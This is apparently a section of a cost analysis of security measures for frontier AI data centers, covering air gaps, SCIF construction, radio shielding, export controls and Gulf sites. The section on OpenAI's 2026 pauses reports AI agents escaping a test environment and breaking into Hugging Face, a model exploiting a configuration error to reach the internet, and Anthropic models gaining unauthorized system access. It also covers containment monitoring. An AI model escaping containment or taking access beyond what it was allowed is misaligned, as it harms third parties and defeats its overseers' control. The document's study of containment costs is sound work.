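Reliability is another problem. Security equipment of this kind usually fails closed, meaning it stops all traffic when it breaks. With two devices at each end, the line goes down if any one of the four fails. If each worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, a single line would be down about 35 hours a year. Spare lines would fix this but would require more encryptors, and the draft lists how to design such backups as an open question.

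Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether any number of encryptors could protect a long-distance link against a leading state. The draft adds hardened conduits and alarms for cables that carry enclave traffic outside the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted. Protecting cables this way is practical between neighboring buildings but much harder over hundreds of kilometers.

### Disconnected clouds for classified work

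AWS's Secret region for classified US government work shows that a cloud provider can install and maintain H100 servers without a connection to the public internet. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full SL5 standard on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for clouds that hold secret information.

These clouds are a limited guide to the overhead of frontier research. An agency that runs a finished model needs a new delivery only when it changes the model or its software. A developer changes its training code constantly and needs new data, so it would go through the same security checks far more often.

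### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The best recent evidence that isolation can stop frontier work comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI model host. OpenAI then moved research work into more isolated environments and stopped jobs that didn't meet its new rules. These measures were meant to contain its own models rather than keep thieves out, but they overlap with those in the SL5 draft.

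On August 7, OpenAI extended the pauses to Astra, then an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI could not rule out that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. It announced isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and more monitoring, and it paused all internal Astra work that didn't yet meet these requirements.

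By August 18, some Astra training and evaluation complied, but OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of jobs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It moved safety research first. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the pauses had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

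| Work that OpenAI stopped | Duration |
|---|---|
| Frontier inference in research clusters, for jobs that could execute code or reach the internet | From the July incident, with restarts job by job |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Astra work below the new security requirements | From August 7, until each job complied |
| The largest planned RL run | Until August 28 |
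| Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |

OpenAI's last pause in frontier model training began when a model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length at 11 days, so the pause would have started on September 20. Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the configuration error to September 2.

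OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't say how many GPU-hours it lost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued. That work could have used some of the free machines, so the idle time could be small. For scale, 10,000 GPUs idle for two weeks would lose 3.4 million GPU-hours, worth about $7 million at $2 per GPU-hour or $42 million at AWS's reservation price for a B200. Fortune also reports outside experts' estimate that OpenAI used $4–15 million of computing to investigate the break-in.

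The two-week and 11-day pauses stopped RL training of the most capable models for a total of 25 days. If the GPUs had been idle throughout, U for that work would be 1.07 over a year. That is an upper limit for these two pauses, but the largest run was delayed for longer. OpenAI was also changing its systems in a hurry, so a company that built the isolation before it needed it should lose less.

OpenAI's new automated monitoring examines models' actions and reasoning during training and testing, which adds a continuing compute overhead. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. Fortune describes this as a 20% burden on aspects of training, but the effect on a whole run is smaller. If half of an RL run's compute goes into generating attempts, monitoring adds about 10% to the total. This overhead belongs in S, and a developer could need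 the monitoring with or without an air gap.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer after its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. It had restarted most RL by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Staff can still open connections for approved uses, so this is far less restrictive than an air gap.

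### Whether frontier research can work behind an air gap

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centers would carry heavy overhead, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. Several facts support him. Research depends on outside code, data and vendors, and each new item would have to wait for screening. Engineers solve many problems by trying things on the machine where they occur. After a serious incident, OpenAI at first kept connections for logs and logins. A competitor without these restrictions could test more ideas in the same time.

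The opposing view is that a company with highly automated research needs little from outside. AI systems would write the code, design the experiments and run them on the company's own machines. They could also check code much faster than people, which would shorten the wait for signatures. However, the draft still requires human review and treats a compromised model as a threat. Most experiments would run in the outer network, where the draft doesn't require full review.

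OpenAI's restart of training on October 1 gives this view some support, because the company now trains its frontier models without internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an offline environment in which models practice searching and browsing on an indexed, stored copy of web pages. Browsing practice, which seemed to need a live connection, can therefore continue without one, although a stored copy goes out of date and can't reproduce everything on the live web. OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without live internet access.

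OpenAI made this change for its models, while the SL5 draft would also isolate the people and systems around them. OpenAI has not announced a ban on interactive coding or a rule that staff must carry all outside data through a staging area. Those rules probably account for most of the waiting, and their overhead depends on how quickly a developer can approve a change. An air gap wastes little GPU time if approvals take an hour. If they take days, the developer would need a large stock of approved jobs to keep its machines busy, and its researchers would still learn more slowly from each failure.

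## Hardened buildings: construction cost and delay

The isolated networks in the SL5 draft run inside buildings that follow ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which hold the most sensitive classified information. Building an AI data center to this standard might add 4–10% to its initial price but about 2–5% to the yearly cost of its computing, because a building outlasts several generations of chips. A year's delay could cost as much as the construction work. These are rough estimates, since nobody appears to have published the price of a frontier AI data center built to SCIF rules.

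### What the rules add

A hardened building is still necessary when data is encrypted, because someone with physical access can attack the hardware that does the encrypting. Shielding also protects against spies who stay outside and measure the machines' radio signals or power draw. Today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such measurements, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report based partly on interviews with security experts.

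The SL5 draft uses only part of ICD 705, and the part depends on the threat. A company that fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys could follow fewer of the rules than one that also fears sabotage or the loss of its research methods. These are the main measures:

| Measure in the SL5 draft | What it involves | Cost grows mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed perimeter | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, soundproofing, no windows | Floor area |
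| Radio shielding of the building | Metal layers that keep radio signals inside | Floor area |
| Power conditioning | Equipment that keeps traces of the computing off the power lines | Power |
| Interlocked entrances | Two sets of doors in sequence, with sensors that detect a second person | Number of entrances |
| Alarmed cable conduits | Hardened pipes with sensors around cables that leave the secure area | Distance between buildings |
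| Shielded racks | A metal enclosure around each rack that runs protected models | Number of racks |
| Two cleared people present | Round-the-clock shifts, plus escorts for visitors | Number of secure areas and of repairs |
| Alarm response | Guards who can arrive within 5 or 15 minutes | Number of sites |

The perimeter costs less per square foot of floor in a larger building because there is less surface to build for each square foot. A room 20 feet square and 10 feet high has four square feet of wall, floor and ceiling per square foot of floor. A single-story hall of 500,000 square feet with 30-foot walls has about 2.2. Denser racks further reduce the cost per megawatt because they need less floor for the same power.

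Some of the soundproofing may be unnecessary in a machine hall, because its purpose is to keep people outside from overhearing conversations, and few take place there. The U.S. Department of Defense's design criteria for its own SCIFs, *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), exempt perimeter doors from the acoustic rules if the area has alarms and nobody discusses secrets in it.

Staffing is a small cost at this scale. Keeping two people in one area around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or about ten employees, allowing for vacations and sick days. At an assumed $300,000 each, that is $3 million a year. A developer would pay this for each secure area, so a few large areas would be cheaper to staff than many small ones. Guard response time is another reason to build large sites. The 5-minute limit applies to secrets not locked in an approved safe, which presumably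 include weights on a running server, so each remote site needs its own guards.

The Defense Department advises designers to keep unencrypted cables inside the perimeter and to avoid alarmed conduits wherever possible, because the conduits need regular inspection. A campus with one large hall would need much less conduit than one with eight smaller buildings.

### Two standards of radio shielding

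Radio shielding comes in two very different strengths. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, from *In Compliance Magazine*, describes the weaker kind, which the ICD 705 specifications show as a layer of foil between sheets of drywall, folded over for several inches at the floor and ceiling. Builders drive screws through the foil when they attach the second sheet, which weakens the shielding. Most pipes and cables pass through without treatment. Where a SCIF is far from the edge of its site, the distance provides much of the protection.

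The other standard, NSA 94-106, requires a complete metal box with shielded doors, filters on every electrical line, and special fittings wherever a pipe, duct or fiber passes through. It can require a reduction of 100 decibels at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz, which leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. According to its manufacturer's data, a foil named in the ICD 705 specifications can't reach 100 decibels above 1.5 gigahertz, even on a small test sample. According to the magazine, many projects cite both standards as if they were interchangeable, which can lead to large cost overruns.

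The SL5 draft calls for the building to follow ICD 705 and for enclosures that meet NSA 94-106 only around the racks that run protected models. This avoids shielding a whole hall, but it multiplies the number of shielded doors and fittings. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in late 2025. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site has about 700 racks of 72 GPUs. No price for a shielded enclosure with enough cooling for such a rack seems to be public. If each enclosure cost $100,000, a figure invented for illustration, 700 would cost $70 million.

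Sources differ on whether ICD 705 itself requires shielding. Under the Defense Department's 2023 criteria, a specialist reviews each project and recommends shielding only where the risk calls for it. SCIFs on American military bases normally don't need it, while those off base or next to a foreign organization may. But *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that a 2025 update made shielding mandatory in walls, ceilings and doors. It also lists filtered power lines and steel honeycomb panels on all sides among the new TEMPEST measures. If the alert is right, prices from before 2025 are too low for new buildings. The SL5 draft requires shielding either way, and suggests that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers.

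### Cooling pipes, power feeds and repairs

Because every opening in a SCIF's perimeter is a weakness, the Defense Department's criteria call for designers to keep openings to a minimum, seal each one on both sides, and leave the walls accessible for inspection. Metal pipes can carry electrical signals out of the building, so each needs either a section of non-conducting material just inside the wall or a heavy grounding wire within six inches of it.

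The designers of these rules had offices and server closets in mind. The criteria describe equipment rooms that produce up to five times as much heat as an office, which is very little compared with an AI data center. Removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes a flow of about 2.4 cubic meters per second. At 2 meters per second, that requires a supply pipe and a return pipe, each about 1.2 meters wide.

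The criteria also require bars or mesh in any vent or duct larger than 96 square inches, unless one of its dimensions is under six inches. If a security manager applied that limit to water pipes, the site would need either bars inside the two large pipes or more than 130 narrow pipes in their place, each separately sealed and grounded.

Liquid cooling still suits a sealed building better than air cooling. Removing the same heat with the same temperature rise would take about 8,300 cubic meters of air per second, roughly 3,500 times the volume of water. That air would need very large openings in the perimeter, and the sound baffles in SCIF ducts would increase the fan power needed. Pumps and chillers can stay outside the perimeter, as the criteria recommend for building equipment, so the technicians who service them don't need escorts.

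The racks are the harder problem because, with shielded enclosures, each of the 700 racks needs its own treated openings for coolant, power and network. The openings for network fiber are the easiest to treat, since fiber without metal parts carries no electrical signal.

Power requirements conflict in a similar way. The criteria call for a separate feeder for sensitive equipment and recommend that power enter a SCIF at a single point. But critical sites need two supplies on separate routes, so an AI data center would have to secure at least two entry points. Sensitive equipment uses a small part of the building's electricity in an ordinary SCIF but nearly all of it in an AI data center, so the power-conditioning equipment has to handle almost the full 100 megawatts.

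Electricity lost in this equipment could cost the site more than the price of the power. In the base case of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, electricity costs less than 5% of revenue, so a 1% loss would add little to the power bill. But if the site can't get more power from the grid, a 1% loss means it can run 1% fewer chips. A new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month in their model, so it would lose about $24 million a year in revenue.

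Sealed enclosures also make frequent repairs harder. Opening a rack's shielded door breaks the shield, so the operator has to shut down all 72 GPUs or accept the leak during the repair. If each rack needed one two-hour repair a month, shutting it down would waste about 0.3% of its time, a loss that belongs in U. Replacement racks also need wide doors. The Defense Department's criteria advise against double doors in the perimeter and allow roll-up doors only where nobody discusses secrets. A SCIF must also warn its occupants whenever an uncleared person is inside, for example with a flashing light. Where outside technicians make repairs every day, the warning would be on for much of the time.

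### The price of secure floor space

The most detailed public cost model is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a spreadsheet for preparing military budgets. The guidance expired in 2014. It starts with the price per square foot of an ordinary office building and adds a multiple of that price for each feature. The multiples depend on the size of the SCIF, the risk of spying, the need for radio shielding, the location and the labor supply. The model separates construction from "security administration", which includes the cost of people who watch the builders to stop anyone planting a listening device.

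In the Corps' example, a headquarters of 43,400 square feet costs $7.0 million. Making 7,500 square feet of it into a SCIF without radio shielding adds $1.5 million for stronger construction and $1.7 million for security administration, which includes guarding the construction work. This raises the price of the whole building by 46%, although the SCIF takes up only 17% of the floor area.

For a SCIF of more than 50,000 square feet in the United States, the model gives these multiples of the office price:

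| Item | Lowest risk, no radio shielding | Highest risk, with radio shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Construction: size | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Construction: acoustic protection or radio shielding | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Construction: labor supply | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Security administration | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Total added | 1.50 | 2.70 |
| Added cost per square foot, at $252 for the office | $379 | $681 |

Radio shielding has a multiple of 1.00, compared with 0.30 for acoustic protection alone, and accounts for the whole difference in construction cost. The $252 per square foot is the Corps' 2012 price for a 7,500-square-foot office. It is too low for today because construction prices have risen, but too high for a large building because big offices cost less per square foot.

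Including the office, a large SCIF would cost $631–$934 per square foot. That is within the $350 to $1,000 range in *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a 2025 article in the trade magazine Area Development, which doesn't include the method behind its figures. The Corps' model also gives higher multiples for sites outside the United States.

To estimate the cost of hardening a data center, it makes more sense to add the Corps' extra dollars per square foot than to apply its percentages. A square foot of data center costs far more than a square foot of office because it includes transformers, generators and cooling equipment, and hardening the building doesn't make that equipment 2.7 times as expensive. If a 100-megawatt site has 500,000 square feet of floor, all of it inside the secure perimeter, the added cost is $190–$340 million, or $1.9–$3.4 million per megawatt.

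### The share of the total bill

Chips dominate the price of an AI data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America's estimate that computing equipment takes about 80% of capital spending in current data centers. The other 20% pays for engineering, construction, electrical systems, cooling and generators. The cost of hardening relative to the whole project is therefore:

**added share = building share × building premium**

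Here "building" means everything except the computing equipment. With three possible premiums, the formula gives:

| Building share of total cost | Premium of 25% | Premium of 50% | Premium of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Bank of America) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |

The 15% result, from a 30% share and a 50% premium, is only an illustration. A 30% share would fit a site with cheaper chips or an unusually expensive power supply, and no measurement supports the 50% premium.

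The floor-area estimate allows a rough check on the premium. If the 100-megawatt site costs $5 billion, including $1 billion for the building, the Corps' $190–$340 million is a premium of 19–34% on the building. That figure excludes the shielded racks, the large power conditioners and the extra work on cooling pipes. A 50% premium would come to $500 million and leave $160–$310 million for these items, which seems reasonable but could be too high or too low. Hardening would then add 4–10% to the site's initial price.

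The effect on the price of a GPU-hour is smaller. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the owner replaces the chips every four years and runs the site for twelve. Spread evenly over those periods, the $4 billion of computing equipment costs $1 billion a year and the building $83 million. A hardening bill of $500 million adds $42 million a year, or 3.8%. Interest at 6% raises this to 4.7%, because it adds proportionally more to the cost of longer-lived assets. The lower bill of $190 million adds a little under 2% with interest. Including electricity and ordinary staff costs would reduce these percentages slightly. The increase belongs in P and is similar to AWS's 4.2% premium for reserved GPUs in its government cloud, though that cloud's list price covers far less protection.

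### What a late opening costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data center one year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. By this estimate, a year's delay costs slightly more than the $500 million for hardening.

The 5.5% loss comes almost entirely from the discount rate. The model discounts future money at about 6% a year, so income that arrives a year later is worth 5.7% less today (1 − 1/1.06). The model also assumes that a late site buys its chips late, so the delay mostly postpones the site's spending and income by a year. At a 10% rate, the same reasoning would give a loss of about 9%.

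The estimate would be much too low if the chips had already arrived. A finished site with idle chips would lose nearly $200 million of revenue a month while the chips aged. A three-month delay would then cost close to $600 million, compared with the model's estimate of $178 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that chips could end up in warehouses if developers commit to fixed delivery dates. They also point out that a model developer with less compute falls behind in research, a loss that the dollar figure for a commercial site doesn't include.

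The model also assumes a 100-megawatt site, which is no longer large enough to train a frontier model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their results tentative and trust the trends more than the exact figures. Because they discount cash flows by whole years, the cost of delay doesn't rise smoothly, and a three-month delay costs almost a third as much as a twelve-month one.

Hardening doesn't necessarily delay a site, because builders could install shielding and secure doors while they wait for the power connection. In the model, an American site that waits for the grid takes about 30 months to start operating, and one with its own gas turbines takes about 18. The shorter schedule leaves less time for this work, so hardening is most likely to add months to the fastest projects.

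The risk of delay comes mainly from parts and approvals. Stolley and colleagues expect long waits for vault doors, specialized seals and foil, and say that accreditation, the official approval of a SCIF, typically takes 12 to 18 months. If that whole period came after the building was otherwise ready, the delay would cost $550 million to about $800 million by the Carnegie model. But under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the building, so a private developer would need government approval only if it wanted to handle classified work. The developer could also arrange many of the inspections during construction.

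### Retrofitting or building to the standard

Converting an existing data center would probably be the most expensive way to get a hardened one. Stolley and colleagues note that retrofitting a SCIF may cost more than rebuilding it, because the shielding has to go into the walls and structure. They also note that the occupants have to move out during the work, which in an AI data center would mean moving out the GPUs. A new 100-megawatt site that shut down for six months would lose about $1.2 billion of revenue, more than the assumed $1 billion price of the building.

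Even ordinary security work goes wrong when it is left until late in a project. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group, lists common mistakes in data center projects that lead to expensive rework, such as putting cable openings and equipment rooms in the wrong places. Some sites open before their perimeter security works. IAPS concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option.

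Suppose, as a rough example, that hardening a building to SL5 costs $500 million during construction. Hardening it later costs $1.7 billion, of which $500 million is for the work and $1.2 billion is for six months of idle chips. Hardening it from the start is then cheaper on average if the chance of needing SL5 exceeds 500/1,700, or 29%. This threshold would be higher if the developer could move its chips to another site during the work, because they would be idle for less time.

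Thiergart and colleagues argue for starting early because secure buildings, special hardware and trained organizations "cannot be retrofitted on short notice", so a company that waits for a clear threat will be years too late. The construction times in the Carnegie model support this argument. A site that waits for the grid needs about 30 months to begin operating and another 12 to reach full capacity. To be complete by the end of 2029, the last year in the draft's target, it would have had to start construction by mid-2026. A site with its own turbines could start as late as mid-2027. Neither date allows time to find land and obtain the first permits.

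The argument against starting now is that the rules may change. The SL5 draft is version 0.1 and leaves open which parts of ICD 705 apply. The 2025 update to ICD 705 has made many existing SCIFs outdated, and Stolley and colleagues expect many, if not most, to need a complete rebuild. A developer could build an expensive shield this year and find that the final standard requires a different one.

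A compromise would be to build in only what is hardest to add later, including shielding under the floor, a few well-placed entry points for pipes and power, space for interlocked entrances, and routes for conduits. The company could add shielded doors, rack enclosures and extra guards when it decided to move to SL5, which the task force wants to be possible within six months. Nobody appears to have priced this design, but it would avoid the worst of the idle time because most of the later work would not require tearing open the building.

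## Security conditions on data centers in the Gulf and elsewhere abroad

Developers that can't find enough electricity at home can build abroad, and several American companies are doing so in the Persian Gulf. The United States allows advanced chips into the region under conditions on who owns them, who runs the site and which customers use it. At a very large site, these conditions probably add about 1% to the yearly cost of computing, while war risk could add several times as much. The published conditions are mainly meant to keep computing power away from China, and none of them limits which model weights a developer may store in the Gulf.

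### Export controls on chips and weights

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. Its rules also apply after delivery, for instance when a foreign owner passes the chips to another company. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced GPUs to about 45 countries, with exceptions for some recipients, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

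In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers don't publish the weights, through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule also set baseline security obligations for foreign data centers that wanted a general authorization to receive chips. The obligations were due to start in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

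The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it on November 19, 2026. The withdrawal removed the control on weights and the data center program (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). BIS can still attach security conditions to individual approvals, but it has no published security requirements that apply to every foreign AI site.

### The Gulf agreements

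The American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 leads the consortium, which includes American partners. The two governments agreed on several conditions:

- The site has to meet "robust US security standards", in the words of the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025).
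- American companies operate the data centers, and only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers get the computing power, as Economy Middle East reported. The governments also promised to improve checks on customers' identities.
- The UAE has to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those on its own soil, according to the White House (2025).

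The chip approvals are separate from this framework:

| Recipient | Chips approved | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-operated site, UAE | December 2024, number not published | Microsoft operates the site |
| G42, UAE | November 2025, up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300s | Security and reporting requirements, without details |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | November 2025, up to 35,000 GB300s | Same as for G42 |
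| Qatar | November 2026, 300,000 | Up to 200,000 for data centers that American companies own, the rest for the state company QAI |

The Microsoft row comes from MEED's *AI chip restriction may slow down GCC data centre boom*, which cites Axios, and the Qatari row comes from the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). For G42 and Humain, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* calls the requirements "rigorous" but doesn't list them. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS was still discussing them with both companies on the day of the announcement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favors building in the Gulf, recommends that the department publish them. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the requirements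 include measures such as confidential computing or bandwidth caps.

The chip counts limited how much computing each country could host. OpenAI's site in Abilene uses about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Humain's 2025 allowance of 35,000 chips needs roughly 70 megawatts, close to the 84-megawatt project that Humain and NVIDIA announced in October 2026, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). Humain's target of more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 would take about 3 million chips, over 80 times that allowance. Qatar's 300,000 chips would use about 600 megawatts.

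### License-free chips in the UAE

BIS lifted most of these limits for the UAE on July 10, 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the Emirati government and a list of approved companies receive advanced chips without a license. The list consists of G42, Core42 (an Emirati computing company), and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Every final recipient and user of the chips has to be on the list, but a company that only buys them or passes them along does not.

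Anthropic isn't on the list. A company that wants to join sends BIS a request, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS then has five days to notify the company and start adding it to the list. Companies not on the list can still apply for individual licenses, which BIS reviews with a presumption of approval.

The paperwork takes little time or money. BIS estimates that a license application takes about 30 minutes and that the July rule will save exporters 25 hours and $950 a year. Exporters still have to check that each recipient is on the list, screen for sanctions and banned parties, and keep records, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The rule also lets the American companies import physical security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their UAE sites without a license.

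The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. To stay on the list, both have to become American companies by then or apply to BIS. The rule doesn't define "American company". EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) quotes the political economist June Park, who expects G42 and Core42 to keep their status without restructuring. If they lose it, they would need a license for each new shipment, which could delay deliveries.

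### Customer checks at sites abroad

Under a further rule, in force since November 19, 2026, a foreign data center needs a license to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 GPUs, according to TechCrunch's conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

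This limit applies even to American-run sites, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and to the approved companies in the UAE. Chip suppliers must obtain records of the data center's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.

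Separate sites that share work over a network count as one site. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) therefore advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers. This would waste little capacity. Suppose an operator confines these customers to 700 GPUs, which are busy 60% of the time, compared with 80% in a shared pool. The same work would need only 525 GPUs in the shared pool, so the separation wastes 175 GPUs, or 0.5% of a site with 35,000. Turning these customers away would avoid that waste, but the operator would lose their revenue.

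The November rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent, such as an American developer in Malaysia, are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report with detailed product information.

These requirements may change, and operators that build compliance systems around them may have to rebuild those systems. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale questions whether the agency has the legal authority to regulate the service without a new law. Congress is also considering a bill that would require location tracking for exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026).

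### Stargate UAE as a worked case

Stargate UAE is the 1-gigawatt cluster planned for the Abu Dhabi campus by G42, OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank. No partner has published what the American conditions cost it, but the kind of cost is clear in most cases:

| Condition | Who probably pays | Form of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to receive chips | OpenAI, Oracle and G42 | Time, mostly before July 2026 |
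| American companies run the site | The operators, who can pass it on to customers | Money, every year |
| Customer checks and records | The operators and chip suppliers | Money, partly one-off |
| Limit on Chinese-owned customers | The operators | Lost revenue or a few idle GPUs |
| US security standards | The companies that build and run the site | Unknown, because the standards are unpublished |
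| Matching investment in the United States | The UAE | Capital, which should earn a return |

The running costs look small next to the price of the hardware. At the rates in the earlier building estimate, a 1-gigawatt site costs about $10.8 billion a year for chips and construction, and a 100-megawatt site about $1.08 billion. The staff numbers and system costs below are invented for illustration:

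| Cost | Assumption | Share of yearly cost at 1 GW | Share at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control system and first audits (one-off) | $100 million, spread over four years | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Customer checks and reports (running) | 50 people at $300,000 a year | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| American operators (running) | $200,000 extra a year for each of 300 people, or 30 at the smaller site | 0.6% | 0.6% |
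| Total | | About 1% | About 4% |

All of these belong in P. The total is higher at the smaller site because the control system and the compliance team cost the same at any size. The table leaves out the cost of meeting the unpublished security standards. If they resembled the building rules in the SL5 draft, they would add another 2–5%, and probably more outside the United States.

The conditions need not leave many GPUs idle. OpenAI would reserve its share of the site even under an ordinary commercial contract, so keeping its machines separate from G42's adds little to U.

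Waiting for permission took much longer than the paperwork. G42 got its first approval six months after the May 2025 announcement, and OpenAI, Oracle and G42 waited almost 14 months before they could import chips without a license. Officials were still trying to start shipments in July 2025, according to *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal* (Combs, 2025). But a data center needs its chips only at the end of construction. The partners planned to have 200 megawatts ready in 2026, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). The July 2026 rule left up to six months for deliveries to meet that date, so much of the wait probably overlapped with construction.

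A developer that applies today faces a shorter wait. If the 35 days for a new listing did delay a finished site, the delay would cost about half a percent of the site's value, at the Carnegie rate of 5.5% a year. Changes in policy are harder to plan for. The National reported that President Trump threatened in November 2026 to tax American companies that build data centers overseas, four months after his administration had made it easier to build them in the UAE.

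### Energy, capital and speed

The Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranks the UAE first among ten countries for returns on a 100-megawatt AI data center, before accounting for war. Sites there take about 22 months to start operating, compared with 24 in the United States. The American site would overtake the Emirati one if it opened about nine months sooner. A 14-month wait for chips would therefore have erased the UAE's advantage if the finished building had sat empty throughout.

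Cheap energy saves a data center relatively little. In the Carnegie model, a 50% rise in American electricity prices costs a site $221 million over its life, so a 50% cut should save about as much, or 2% of the site's value. That would cover the cost of export conditions at a large site (1%) but not at a small one (4%).

Gulf capital may attract developers more. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that several frontier developers depend on private investors and that Gulf funds have invested in AI infrastructure. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. An extra 1% on the cost of computing is minor for a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars from the same region. However, Gulf investors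 also finance data centers in the United States, so developers don't always have to build in the Gulf to get this funding.

### The drone strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, during the U.S.-Iran war, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers in the Middle East. Brookings reports structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Two of the buildings were in the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM, and the strikes damaged two of AWS's zones there. (A zone is a group of data centers meant to keep working when another group fails.) In September, AWS said it could not restore data customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones. Iran has also publicly threatened Stargate UAE, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

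The strikes showed the need for protection against drones, which the SL5 draft's building rules barely address. Foil in the walls and interlocked doors guard against spies, but a drone can shut down a cluster by hitting its cooling equipment, transformers or generators. In the Gulf, cooling equipment outside the secure perimeter needs its own protection. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground halls, jamming and air defense as options, but warns that they are costly and may fail against repeated attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

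Insurance gives a rough price for the danger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf became 19 times as expensive after the fighting began, at $5 million for $100 million of coverage. The study's own scenarios assume much lower premiums, along with delays and higher construction costs:

| Scenario | Yearly war premium (share of capital cost) | Premium for a $5 billion, 100 MW site | Added to yearly cost of computing | Returns compared with a US site |
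|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short war, six-month delay | 0.5% | $25 million | 2.3% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war, one-year delay | 1% | $50 million | 4.6% | 7.8% lower |
| Wartime estimate, if it lasted a full year | 5% | $250 million | 23% | Not modeled |

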